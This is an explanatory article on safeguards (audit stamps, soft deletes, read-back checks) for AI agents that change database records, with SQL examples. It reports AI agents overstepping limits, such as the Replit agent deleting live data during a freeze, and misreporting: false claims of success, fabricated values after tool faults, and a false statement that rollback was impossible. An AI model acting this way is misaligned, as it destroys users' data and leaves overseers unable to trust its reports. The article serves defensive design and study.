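# Audit stamps, soft deletes and read-back confirmation for AI agents that modify records

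## What can go wrong when an AI agent changes a record?

Audit stamps, soft deletes and read-back confirmation are safeguards for software in which an AI program changes stored data on someone's behalf. An audit stamp records who made a change, for whom, when and why, along with the values before and after. A soft delete marks an item as deleted or archived so that ordinary searches skip it, but keeps the data in place so that the change can be reversed. In read-back confirmation, the program fetches the stored item after the change, compares it with the intended result to check that the change happened as stated, and quotes the old and new values to the people concerned.

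A record describes one item, such as a customer, an order or a support ticket, in named fields such as phone number or status. A database keeps records in tables, one record per row, and lets many people and programs read and change them at once. An agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that acts through tools. The model only produces text. When that text follows an agreed format, such as a function name and a customer number, the surrounding program runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. This exchange is a tool call. Some tool calls only read records. A call that creates, changes or removes a record is a write.

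*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a tool call by its action, its response, and the state of the world before and after. The model receives the response but has to make another call to check the new state. Most agent software treats the response as an accurate description of that state.

A person who reads a wrong answer in a chat can doubt it before acting on it, but a wrong value in a record remains after the conversation ends, and other systems use it. The warehouse ships to the address on file and the billing program charges the account on file, and neither can detect that an agent entered the value by mistake. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, AI consultant CJ Combs gives the example of a cleaning company whose staff upload forms for finished jobs. An agent decides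 whether each form updates an existing record or becomes a new one. If it overwrites a good record, the timeline of jobs is wrong, which could affect what the company pays out.

### One duplicate customer

Suppose that a shop has two records for the same person.

| Record | Name | Orders | Version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4127 | Ana Ruiz | 12 | 7 | active |
| 4172 | Ana Ruiz | 0 | 2 | active |

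The version is a counter that goes up by one with every change. The shop's owner asks an agent to remove the duplicate. The sensible result is that record 4172 has the status "archived" and version 3, and that 4127 stays as it was. In SQL, the usual language for database commands, the write is short:

`UPDATE customers SET status = 'archived', version = 3 WHERE id = 4172;`

Suppose the agent transposes two digits and writes 4127 instead, with 8 as the new version number and the rest of the command unchanged. Record 4127 exists, so the database carries out the command and returns "1 row changed", the same message it would have returned for the right record. Ana's twelve orders are now linked to a customer record that the shop's staff no longer see. Changing the wrong record is an ordinary kind of mistake. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined the failures of the best-scoring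 agent in a test of 420 office tasks and found that it typically picked the wrong one of two similarly named records or searched with a slightly wrong filter.

The agent may also take "remove" literally and send `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 4172;`. This is a hard delete, and only a backup can bring the row back. Customer 4172 has no orders, but the row held Ana's new phone number. If the agent also transposes the digits and deletes 4127, it could do more damage. Depending on how the shop set up its database, the command deletes the twelve orders too, leaves them pointing at a customer who no longer exists, or fails with an error. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a test of coding agents, includes a group of tasks built around choices like this, where an agent can reset a whole database although a targeted change would do. Even the best of the 13 models tested committed a harmful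 violation in more than 54% of runs, though that figure also covers tasks with malicious instructions planted in the files and tasks with warnings that the agent had to discover.

A third possible failure is that the write changes nothing but the agent reports success. Suppose a shop assistant corrects the phone number on record 4172 after the agent has read it, which moves the record from version 2 to version 3. To avoid overwriting other people's work, the tool adds a version check to the write, `AND version = 2`, which no longer matches any row. The database returns "0 rows changed" rather than an error, because the command ran properly. If the tool passes on only "OK", or the model ignores the zero, the agent tells the owner that the duplicate is gone.

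Liu and colleagues describe a test run in which a user, back from leave, asked an agent to switch off an automatic email reply. The agent chose the right mailbox out of two and called the right tool, but sent the word "False" as text where the software needed the logical value false. Software of this kind treats any non-empty text as true, so the automatic reply stayed on. The call returned no error, and the agent reported success, quoting the returned record as evidence.

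Finally, the response may never arrive. The agent sends a correct write for 4172, the network stalls, and the tool returns a timeout. The write may or may not have gone through. If it did, sending it again does little damage here, since archiving an archived record changes nothing that matters. But if the shop's tool also emails the customer about the closed account, Ana gets two emails. And if the tool takes a name instead of a number and archives the newest active record for "Ana Ruiz", the first call archives 4172 and the second archives 4127.

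Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues simulated two tasks, activating a customer and recording an invoice, and injected timeouts and other faults at three levels of severity. An agent that retried without checking produced duplicate effects in 20% of runs at the mildest level of the customer task and in 76% at the harshest level of the invoice task. These rates reflect the retry rule more than the model, since the agent was instructed to retry this way and each call at the harshest level had a 35% chance of timing out. On the invoice task, the retrying agent reached the correct final state in at least 96% of runs at every level, so checking only the final state would have missed most of the duplicates.

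### The Replit deletion of July 2025

The best-known case of an agent damaging live records involved Replit, a company whose service lets people build software by describing what they want. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's agent and posting about it on X. The project was under a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in the live system was supposed to change. Lemkin had also given the agent a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). The agent still ran commands on the live database and wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune reported.

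When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent said it had run unauthorised commands, "panicked" when queries came back empty, and destroyed months of work. Asked to rate the damage, it gave 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes, according to Tom's Hardware. Many headlines repeated the agent's statements, which are poor evidence of what happened. A language model asked to explain an earlier action generates a plausible explanation, and nothing ties that explanation to the commands that actually ran. A log that the database wrote at the time would have been better evidence.

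The agent then falsely told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that all versions of the database were gone. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to a post that LatestLY reproduced. The Stack quoted a description of the feature that lists "any database changes" among the things a rollback reverses, so the correct answer was available in writing. Replit says the agent hallucinated, meaning that it produced fluent output with no basis in fact. Patrick Purvis, a Replit spokesperson, told IT Brew that saved checkpoints had made the recovery possible and that the company had since made the agent search its documentation before answering such questions.

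Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". The company began separating development databases from the production databases that real users depend on. It also announced better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. Masad pointed out that Replit had backups and a one-click restore, and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, NDTV reported.

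Separating the databases is probably the most important of these repairs. Whatever form the freeze took, the agent could still write to live data, and an instruction is weak protection because a model can fail to follow it. The false statement about the rollback deserves as much attention as the deletion, because the data was recoverable and a more trusting user would have given up and lost it. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account instead of relying on it. He was fortunate that the checkpoints existed. Recovery was also in question after data was deleted at another company, PocketOS.

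### Errors in the steps that change data

One incident is little evidence of how much writes matter compared with everything else an agent does. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *SABER*, a paper unrelated to the coding test of the same name above. They used τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where an agent changes flight bookings or shop orders for a simulated customer. They divided each run into mutating steps, which change the stored data, and non-mutating steps, which only gather information. They then counted how many more or fewer steps of each type a run had than a successful reference run, and fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model, to estimate how each difference shifts the odds of success.

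| Model | Tasks | Change in odds per extra or missing write | Change in odds per extra or missing other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | −65% | −1% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | −87% | −4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Retail | −55% | −2% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | −91% | −11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | −92% | −9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | −96% | −19% |

An agent that succeeds three times in four has odds of 3 to 1. Cutting those odds by 96% lowers its success rate to about 11%, while cutting them by 19% lowers it only to about 71%. For GPT-5 on both sets of tasks, and for Qwen3-Thinking on retail, the effect of non-mutating steps was too small to distinguish from chance. Mutating steps made up only 14–18% of all steps.

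Part of this gap comes from the way τ-bench marks its tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) explains that the airline tools carry out any well-formed call, including ones that the airline's policy forbids, and that the marking compares the final database with the correct one. An extra booking therefore spoils the comparison almost by definition, while an extra search has no effect on it. The regression also counts only the number of writes, not whether they changed the right record. An agent that archives record 4127 instead of 4172 makes one write, just as the reference run does, so it gets a perfect score of zero on this measure. The finding supports putting checks on writes, which adds little work because there are few of them, but it does not measure how often a write goes wrong.

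Cuadron and colleagues tried such a check, in which a second model recognises a call that would change data, restates it in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. Their full system also repeats the relevant rules just before the write and trims old material from the conversation. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, confirmation alone raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate from 58.0% to 68.7%, repeating the rules alone raised it to 68.0%, and the two together raised it to 78.7%. With the full system, however, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on the corrected retail tasks fell from 82.3% to 81.0%. The user in these tests was also a language model, presumably more patient than a person would be.

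These models date from 2025, and the best models now cause far fewer harmful side effects. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) reran 690 office tasks and counted side effects such as an email sent to the wrong person. GPT-4 had caused them in 26% of tasks in 2024, while Claude Fable 5 caused them in 1.9%, or about 13 tasks. Updating the wrong calendar event, once a common error, had disappeared among the leading models. The comparison over time is loose because the test changed and its answers have been public since 2024. Cheaper models did much worse, with GPT-5.4-mini causing harm in 30.3% of tasks and Mistral Small 4 in 44.3%. The test database also held only 200 customers, so two customers were less likely to share a name than in a real database.

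Agents make unauthorised writes more often when a request is ambiguous. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) compared every write by 11 models with a list of the writes that the user had authorised, over 2,211 runs with email, calendar and ticket tools. The agent made a write outside the list in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% when the request fitted more than one item, although the models had instructions to ask in such cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most careful of the 11, still wrote without asking in 20% of the ambiguous tasks. "Remove the duplicate" is ambiguous in this way for an agent that has not looked at the order counts.

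Studies of failed runs disagree about which error is most common, largely because they sort errors differently. Among the database errors that Liu and colleagues examined, 60% involved a wrong record or value, 28% were required writes that the agent never made, and 11% were redundant or duplicate writes. *LedgerAgent* (2026) found that missed actions were more common in customer-service tasks, making up 70.3% of failures, compared with 20.4% for calls with wrong details. Often the agent looked everything up correctly, then met a complication such as a limit on a payment method, and stopped or handed the customer to a human. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) puts missing, incomplete and misdirected writes in a single category, which appeared in 95.4% of failed runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives each failure one main cause, and attributes 10.3% to wrong updates and 79.9% to trouble with tools.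 In the tool cases, agents failed to recover from an error or a fruitless search, and sometimes carried on as if the action had succeeded.

The choice of safeguard depends on whether a write is wrong or missing. If the agent wrongly archives record 4127, the change leaves an entry that someone can find and reverse. If it never archives record 4172, there is no change to stamp or reverse, and the only way to discover the failure is to look at the record.

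## Why is an unnoticed mismatch dangerous, and how common is it?

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues describe a tool call as having two channels. The effect channel is the path by which the call changes stored data, and the response channel is the path by which the reply reaches the agent. They call a tool atomic if its response always describes the change correctly. Either the write happened in full and the response confirms it, or nothing happened and the response reports a failure.

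Many business systems cannot guarantee this. A call can time out even though the write went through. Some databases keep several copies of the data and update them one after another, so a read straight after a write can return the old value. A single call can also set off several changes, and some of them may fail while the tool still returns a success code.

A silent mismatch occurs when the two channels disagree and no error reveals it. The table shows five ways this could happen when the shop's agent tries to archive Ana's duplicate record, 4172, and keep 4127.

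| Mismatch | What happens to the data | What the agent receives | What the agent tells the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No write made | Nothing, because the agent only searched | Search results | The duplicate is gone |
| Wrong record | 4127 becomes archived and 4172 stays active | "1 row changed" | The duplicate is gone |
| Partial write | 4172 becomes archived, but Ana's new phone number never reaches 4127 | "OK" | The records are merged |
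| Zero rows matched | Nothing, because 4172 has moved to version 3 | "0 rows changed", or just "OK" | The duplicate is gone |
| Write succeeded but returned an error | 4172 becomes archived | A timeout | The change failed |

The timeout produces an error, though a misleading one. The other four cases are false successes, in which the agent claims success but the stored data contradict it. Of these, the row count that a database returns reveals only the case where no row matched.

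Similar mismatches appear in tests of agents outside customer service. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a test of agents that work across several devices, lists missing steps, wrong targets and wrong values among the reasons agents incorrectly declared a task complete. Another reason was that the agent tried to save or send something and never checked whether the result was there. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the code to the main project, but the request it was working on tracked a different copy.

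A mismatch can also begin before the write, in the data the agent reads. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases through small programs called wrappers. They looked for calls that appeared to succeed but returned incomplete or altered information without warning the agent or the user. They confirmed 91 such failures by hand across 15 databases. They traced 52 to the databases' own programming interfaces and 25 to the wrappers, so a better model would not have prevented most of them. The most common problem was missing data or fields.

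In an example from Singh and colleagues, an interface returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent describes them as "the records". They call this silent amplification, because the agent turns a limit in the tool into a false claim. If the shop's customer search had the same limit, record 4172 might fall outside the first 1,000 results, and the agent would tell the owner that Ana has no duplicate. The 91 failures came from 198 test cases built around suspected problems, and Singh and colleagues warn against reading the proportion as a typical failure rate.

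### Why silence does more harm than a crash

A crash stops the work, and someone usually investigates. A false success looks the same as a real one, so the owner reads that the duplicate is gone, closes the request and has no reason to open record 4172 again. If the shop then posts a voucher to every active customer, Ana gets two. By the time anyone notices, other changes may depend on the wrong record and need repair too.

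An agent can build on its own false report within minutes. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. The agent had to book a flight on a website and then enter it in a calendar. It clicked the "Pay" button, and the browser tool returned an instruction to take a snapshot to see what had changed. The agent waited instead, then said it could see a message confirming the payment. No tool output contained that message, and the next snapshot still showed the payment form.

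The agent clicked again and, without taking a snapshot, said it could see the reservation details. It then created two events in a real Google Calendar, with a reservation number, flight numbers, times and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete.

At that point the false claim was in both the agent's message and the calendar, so a colleague who doubted the message could have checked the calendar and found apparent confirmation. A clear payment error from the website would at least have given the agent a reason to stop before it wrote to the calendar.

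In another run, an agent emailed a new employee to say that the staff handbook was attached. The email had no attachment, although the agent had noted two steps earlier that it could not attach the file. A third agent, handling a refund, revealed confidential risk flags to the customer and then reported that it had not. Baek and colleagues found these cases by reading a sample of runs, so they show what can happen but not how often.

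The refund case shows why this is a safety problem as well as a nuisance. People who supervise many agents cannot inspect every write, so they use the agents' reports to decide what to check. A false report steers them away from the cases that most need attention, as the Replit agent's false statement about rollback could have done. This is true whether or not the model has anything like an intention to deceive.

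### How often agents falsely report success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 runs by eight models on airline, retail and telecom tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to the simulated customer-service desk τ-bench. Like τ-bench, τ²-bench grades runs on the final data, not on what the agent said.

The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 616 of these (35.6%), the agent claimed in its closing message that the work was done, for example that a refund had gone through. In another 753, the agent admitted that it could not finish or passed the customer to a human, and the remaining 361 were unclear. Advani classified the messages using lists of typical phrases, and a human check of 200 runs matched this classification in 91.5% of cases.

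False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Qwen's reasoning in failed runs tended to be an argument that the request should have worked rather than a check of whether it had.

Someone who is told that a task is complete needs a different figure, the share of such messages that are false. Advani does not report it, but the counts allow an estimate. If the agent claimed completion in all 8,146 successful runs, it made 8,762 claims in total, and 616 of them, or 7%, were false. If the 361 unclear messages were also false claims, the share rises to about 11%. The share would also be higher if some successful runs ended without a claim, for instance because the right outcome was to refuse the request.

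The rate of false successes varied widely between domains. They made up 45–48% of failures in airline and retail, but only 3% in telecom. On the same assumption as before, about 12% of completion claims in airline and retail were false, compared with 0.4% in telecom. Only the agent can change the data in airline and retail, whereas the simulated user in telecom can also act and check the state, so a false claim may be discovered during the conversation.

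That explanation is plausible but weakly supported. The 3% represents 15 runs, and telecom is the only domain of its kind in the test. Advani treats the result as an observation, not as proof that a second observer prevents false claims. Telecom tasks also differ in content, and the phrase lists lean towards refunds, orders and reservations. Still, telecom had a similar proportion of unclear messages to the other domains, so the lists probably did not miss many claims.

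Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, where agents carry out personal tasks such as payments and shopping through software interfaces. These agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so their wording doesn't need to be interpreted. Of the 1,879 failed runs with such a status, the agent had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%). The rate was highest on the easiest tasks, at 88.2%. Typically, an agent that falsely claimed success had read data repeatedly and changed nothing, which is the "no write made" case in the table above.

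This figure needs more caution than the τ²-bench one. The AppWorld models date from around 2024 and include GPT-4o. Advani also excluded 3,120 runs that ended with no status and two agent designs that always write "success" when they finish. By the published counts, the remaining designs made 2,014 claims of success, and about 71% of them were false.

### Why a second model is a poor judge of the transcript

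Advani had five models read conversations and look for false successes, using five different prompts, and none detected them reliably. Advani scored these judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best result on τ²-bench was 0.64, and giving the judges the full task description, including the expected actions, did not improve it. The best result on AppWorld was 0.54.

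The judges relied on tone, rating confident closing messages as more complete than honest admissions of failure regardless of what had happened to the data. They did worse than chance at telling false successes from honest failures, because an agent that admitted a problem looked more suspicious to them than one that claimed to have solved it. On AppWorld, which had no closing messages, they tended to treat a long series of calls as a sign of success.

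A much simpler program, which weighs words and word pairs in the closing message, did better. It takes about a thousandth of a second per run and reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it was not trained on. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. If 1,000 runs claimed completion and about 70 of those claims were false, staff would review 100 runs, find 50 false claims and miss 20.

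Advani compares the 72% with 13% for the best judge, but that comparison seems unfair. The judges worked on a smaller set in which almost half of the relevant runs were false successes, so flagging 10% of runs could have caught at most about a fifth of them. The simple program still does better on AUROC, which is a better guide. But it learns how agents phrase things, and its AUROC fell below 0.70 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail, or the reverse. For high-stakes work, Advani recommends comparing the agent's claims with the stored data directly.

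### What happens when a tool returns bad data

Advani's runs show how often agents make false claims, but not why. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) studied the causes by making tools fail on purpose. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, small databases, a web server and a command line, and made one call in each run fail in one of nine ways. Each task either had another way to reach the answer or allowed the agent to report honestly that the data were unavailable. The 2,100 runs with a fault produced these results.

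| Agent | Fabricated | Correct | Reported failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

"Fabricated" covers any wrong or unsupported value that the agent stated as fact, even if the agent did not invent it. In one run, a faulty read returned only half of the rows in a sales table. The agent added them up correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

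Agents fabricated answers most often when they received partial data of this kind. They did so in 38.3% of runs with that fault, compared with 15.3% when the system denied them access to a file. Kaynar and colleagues then changed only the content of the faulty response. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the response contained misleading partial data, and in 16.0% when it plainly stated that the data were unavailable.

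The experimenters attribute fabrication to "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts bad data at first sight and builds on it. When a fault returned partial or garbled data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7% of runs, so repeated failure does not seem to cause fabrication. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall when the experimenters removed the agents' reasoning before each action.

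Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault affects fabrication more than the model does, but the difference in their data is small. Fault type explains about 6% of the variation, and the model explains about 4%. Most of the variation comes from other factors, such as the task.

They also built a monitor to catch fabricated answers, using a second, stronger model that becomes active after an error appears and can send the agent a correction. Before the agent submits its final answer, ordinary code recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows that the tools returned. It also searches the tool outputs for the answer's main values and sends the answer back if none of them appears. If the answer contains no value to check, the code prompts the agent to restate it. The second model then checks only whether the answer fits the question. The agent can revise once after an objection,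 so a mistaken objection need not ruin a correct answer.

Code does most of this work because an early version, which simply asked the second model whether an answer was fabricated, raised almost as many objections to correct answers (39 of 118) as to wrong ones (46 of 118).

With the full monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabricated ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Claude Haiku also fabricated less, but it gave fewer correct answers. The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Incomplete data produce no error to trigger the monitor, and a total calculated from incomplete rows still matches the rows the agent received.

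The same weakness would matter for writes, because the monitor compares the agent's answer with the tool's response, not with the stored data. If the shop's tool returns "OK" after matching no rows, the agent's claim that "the duplicate is archived" agrees with that response, and the monitor would not flag the error.

### What changes when the tool states that it failed

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps to label a failure clearly. The researchers asked for facts that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, forced the model to call the tool, and always returned something useless. Most of the experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value that the tool had not supplied, or if it refused and gave a false reason, such as a company policy. With a typical business prompt,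 14.1% of 688 responses were dishonest. The rate varied with the type of failure.

| What the tool returned | Status in the response | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| The word "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | OK | 45.3% |
| Corrupted characters | OK | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | OK | 18.6% |
| The wrong fields | OK | 14.0% |
| An empty result | OK | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
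| A server error | Error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | Error | 0.0% |

Incomplete data led to the most fabrication in the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, but cut-off responses caused little trouble here. This is probably because a missing account balance is obvious, while half a sales table looks complete.

Sethi and colleagues then added a short instruction to the prompt. Before answering, the model had to print a line marking the retrieval as "OK", or as "FAILED" if the tool had returned no usable value. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Of the 688 items, 92 improved and one got worse. Instructions to verify the data, without a label for failure, only reduced the rate to 4.5% or 6.5%. The added instruction also worked with the standard prompts of three popular agent frameworks, though less completely. With CrewAI's prompt, for example, it cut the rate from 28.3% to 6.1%.

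The experiment could not measure how often the instruction would make a model reject good data, because every tool response was unusable and "FAILED" was always the right label. The model that graded the responses came from the same family as the model under test, and humans validated only 30 responses.

A clear error message doesn't always prevent fabrication either. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, agents still fabricated in 13–15% of runs after being refused access. Their tasks took several steps and offered other places to look, which gave the agent more chances to go wrong. An instruction never to fabricate reduced the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it didn't help with partial data, where an agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed.

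Tools that change records should turn silent failures into explicit errors. Sethi and colleagues suggest doing this in the tool, before the response reaches the model. The shop's tool could return "error: no record matched" instead of passing on a zero. Sethi and colleagues tested only reads, but an "OK" that hides a zero resembles the cases in which their model did worst.

### Do current models report more accurately?

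These figures do not directly measure how often mismatches occur in a working business. Kaynar and colleagues and Sethi and colleagues injected the faults themselves, so their results apply only once a fault has occurred. For example, if agents received partial data in one task in a hundred and fabricated in 38% of those cases, they would give about four wrong answers per thousand tasks. Advani's runs contain no injected faults, but they come from a benchmark with simulated customers. None of the three studies counted mismatches in a company's live records.

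A more serious objection is that most of the models in these experiments are well behind the best current ones. Some evidence suggests newer models are far more accurate. According to Digital Applied (2026), which summarised test results published by Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries in 65.2% of cases when asked to describe a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 3.7% of cases and Claude Fable 5 in 4.6%.

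Other tests of recent models found much worse results. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review every file in a collection and report how they had done it. Each collection was small enough for the models to take in whole, and a file counted as covered if the agent had seen just one line unique to it. Even so, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap in its report. That rate was 59% for Claude Opus 5, about 75% for Claude Fable 5 and 95% for GPT-5.6-sol.

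Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. More capable models were no more likely to admit that their review was incomplete. These rates come from demanding reviews that Smyth and colleagues designed to bring out false claims, and they concern reading files rather than writing to them.

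The two sets of results are compatible. In Anthropic's test, the session contained failing tests that the agent could see. In the file reviews, the agent had to work out from its own list of calls that it had skipped a file. Sethi and colleagues found the same divide between stated and unstated failures in an older model. Newer models may therefore have become much better at reporting failures they are shown but improved less at discovering unstated ones, such as a write that matches no rows and returns "OK".

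Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may contribute to the problem, because graders who see only a convincing final report may reward the appearance of finished work. They did not test this, but they note that OpenAI blamed such grading for false claims by its model o3. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

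There is also some evidence from real use. Smyth and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues (2026), who searched 20,574 sessions with coding agents for misaligned behaviour and found that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.6% of the misaligned episodes they found. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of models and the software that runs them, 35 of 45 failed tasks ended with a final report, and in all 35 the agent claimed to have verified every requirement. In three of them, the agent had noticed a discrepancy during its checks and blamed it on something other than its own work.

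Agents that control robots also falsely claim success, in a setting where the result is visible. *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tested recent models, found false claims of success in 15.0%, 26.8% and 34.2% of failed attempts, depending on the agent. *RUIBench* (2026) found higher rates for two coding agents, 82.1% of failed attempts for Claude Code and 70.9% for Codex. Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without looking at the scene again, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims without doing so.

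The agents had often already received evidence that their claims were false. A fresh model shown only the last images the agent had received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Advani's judges did far worse with full transcripts, probably because a transcript mostly shows what the agent and its tools reported, while an image shows the state of the world.

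## What should be recorded each time an agent changes something?

An audit stamp, unlike a transcript, describes the change itself, and software other than the agent supplies nearly all of it. Suppose the shop's agent correctly archives Ana's duplicate, record 4172. A full stamp for that write could look like this.

| Field | Entry | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model version | shop-agent-7, model release 5.2 | Gateway |
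| Session | s-8841 | Gateway |
| Acting for | The owner, user 12 | Gateway |
| Permission used | Grant g-301, "archive customers" | Gateway |
| Time | 1 December 2026, 10:42:07 UTC | Database |
| Record and version | Customer 4172, version 2 to 3 | Database |
| Old and new values | Status: "active" to "archived" | Database |
| Request reference | r-5531, the owner's message "remove the duplicate" | Gateway |
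| Stated reason | "Duplicate of 4127, has no orders" | Agent |

The gateway is a program that sits between the agent and the company's systems and handles every tool call. Only the stated reason comes from the model.

The model version matters because the shop may move the same agent to a new model overnight. If the agent starts archiving records by mistake the next day, staff can trace the errors to the switch. The session number groups all the writes from one run, so someone who finds one mistake can list the run's other writes. If the stamps for a record jump from version 3 to version 5, the version numbers show that one change left no stamp. The request reference lets a reader compare the owner's exact words with what the agent did. The old values also make it possible to reverse the change.

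### The agent, the person and the permission

The quickest way to connect an agent to a company's software is to give it an employee's login, but every stamp then names the employee. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, warns that an investigator cannot tell from any log whether the agent or the person was responsible. If the shop's agent used the owner's login and archived customer 4127 by mistake, the stamp would be the same as if the owner had made the mistake.

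Zhao (2026) gives a constructed example of this problem in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. A company's mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's own log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual route, its log may have lost an entry, or a person may have sent the email, since people also use the account. The auditor has to leave the question open.

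The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo describe credential sharing as an old security mistake that agents have made common again. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes agent identifiers that nobody can reassign. Otherwise, an old stamp could appear to refer to a newer agent with the same identifier.

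OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over a password. The program receives an access token, which it presents with each request. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to put the agent's identity in a token field named `client_id` and the person's in one named `sub`. The gateway checks the token and copies both identities into the stamp, so the model cannot change either one by writing a different name in a tool call.

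A stamp needs more than two identities when agents pass work to one another. Tallam (2026) observes in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that existing permission systems typically keep only the most recent caller in such a chain. If the owner's assistant asks a separate clean-up agent to archive 4172, the stamp should name both agents and the owner.

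The permission field should refer to a grant from a separate system, because an agent's note that "the owner approved" proves little. In another of Zhao's examples, an agent's log shows that a user confirmed an email in the chat window, but the authorisation server, which issues permissions, has no matching grant. The email therefore broke the company's policy.

### Four ways to store the history

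The simplest method adds columns such as `updated_by` and `updated_at` to the customer table, but each change overwrites the previous values. If the agent wrongly archives customer 4127 at 10:42 and a billing program updates the same row at midnight, the columns will show only the billing program's update. They also don't record the customer's old status, and a hard delete removes them along with the row.

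A history table keeps every change. A trigger, a small program that the database runs whenever a table changes, can fill it automatically. This version is for PostgreSQL, a common database system:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION stamp_customer() RETURNS trigger AS $$
BEGIN
  INSERT INTO customer_history
    (record_id, changed_at, login, agent,
     acting_for, request_ref, old_row, new_row)
  VALUES
    (COALESCE(NEW.id, OLD.id), now(), session_user,
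     current_setting('app.agent', true),
     current_setting('app.person', true),
     current_setting('app.request', true),
     to_jsonb(OLD), to_jsonb(NEW));
  RETURN NULL;
END;
$$ LANGUAGE plpgsql SECURITY DEFINER;

CREATE TRIGGER customer_stamp
AFTER INSERT OR UPDATE OR DELETE ON customers
FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION stamp_customer();
```

The trigger stores complete copies of the row before (`OLD`) and after (`NEW`) the change. The `current_setting` values are labels that the gateway attaches to the database connection before it passes on the write. The gateway can attach the session, permission and stated reason the same way. `SECURITY DEFINER` makes the trigger run with its creator's rights, so the agent's login needs no access to the history table and cannot edit it.

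The trigger runs in the same transaction as the write, so the database completes both or neither. While the trigger is active, an update to a customer record cannot go through without its stamp. However, an administrator can switch the trigger off, and the `TRUNCATE` command empties a table without running it. An agent that can send any SQL can also change the labels, so it should have its own login and a fixed set of tools.

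Some databases can keep old versions without a trigger. In MariaDB, one command turns an ordinary table into a system-versioned table, also known as a temporal table, and a query can then ask for the data as they stood at a given time:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ADD SYSTEM VERSIONING;

SELECT status FROM customers
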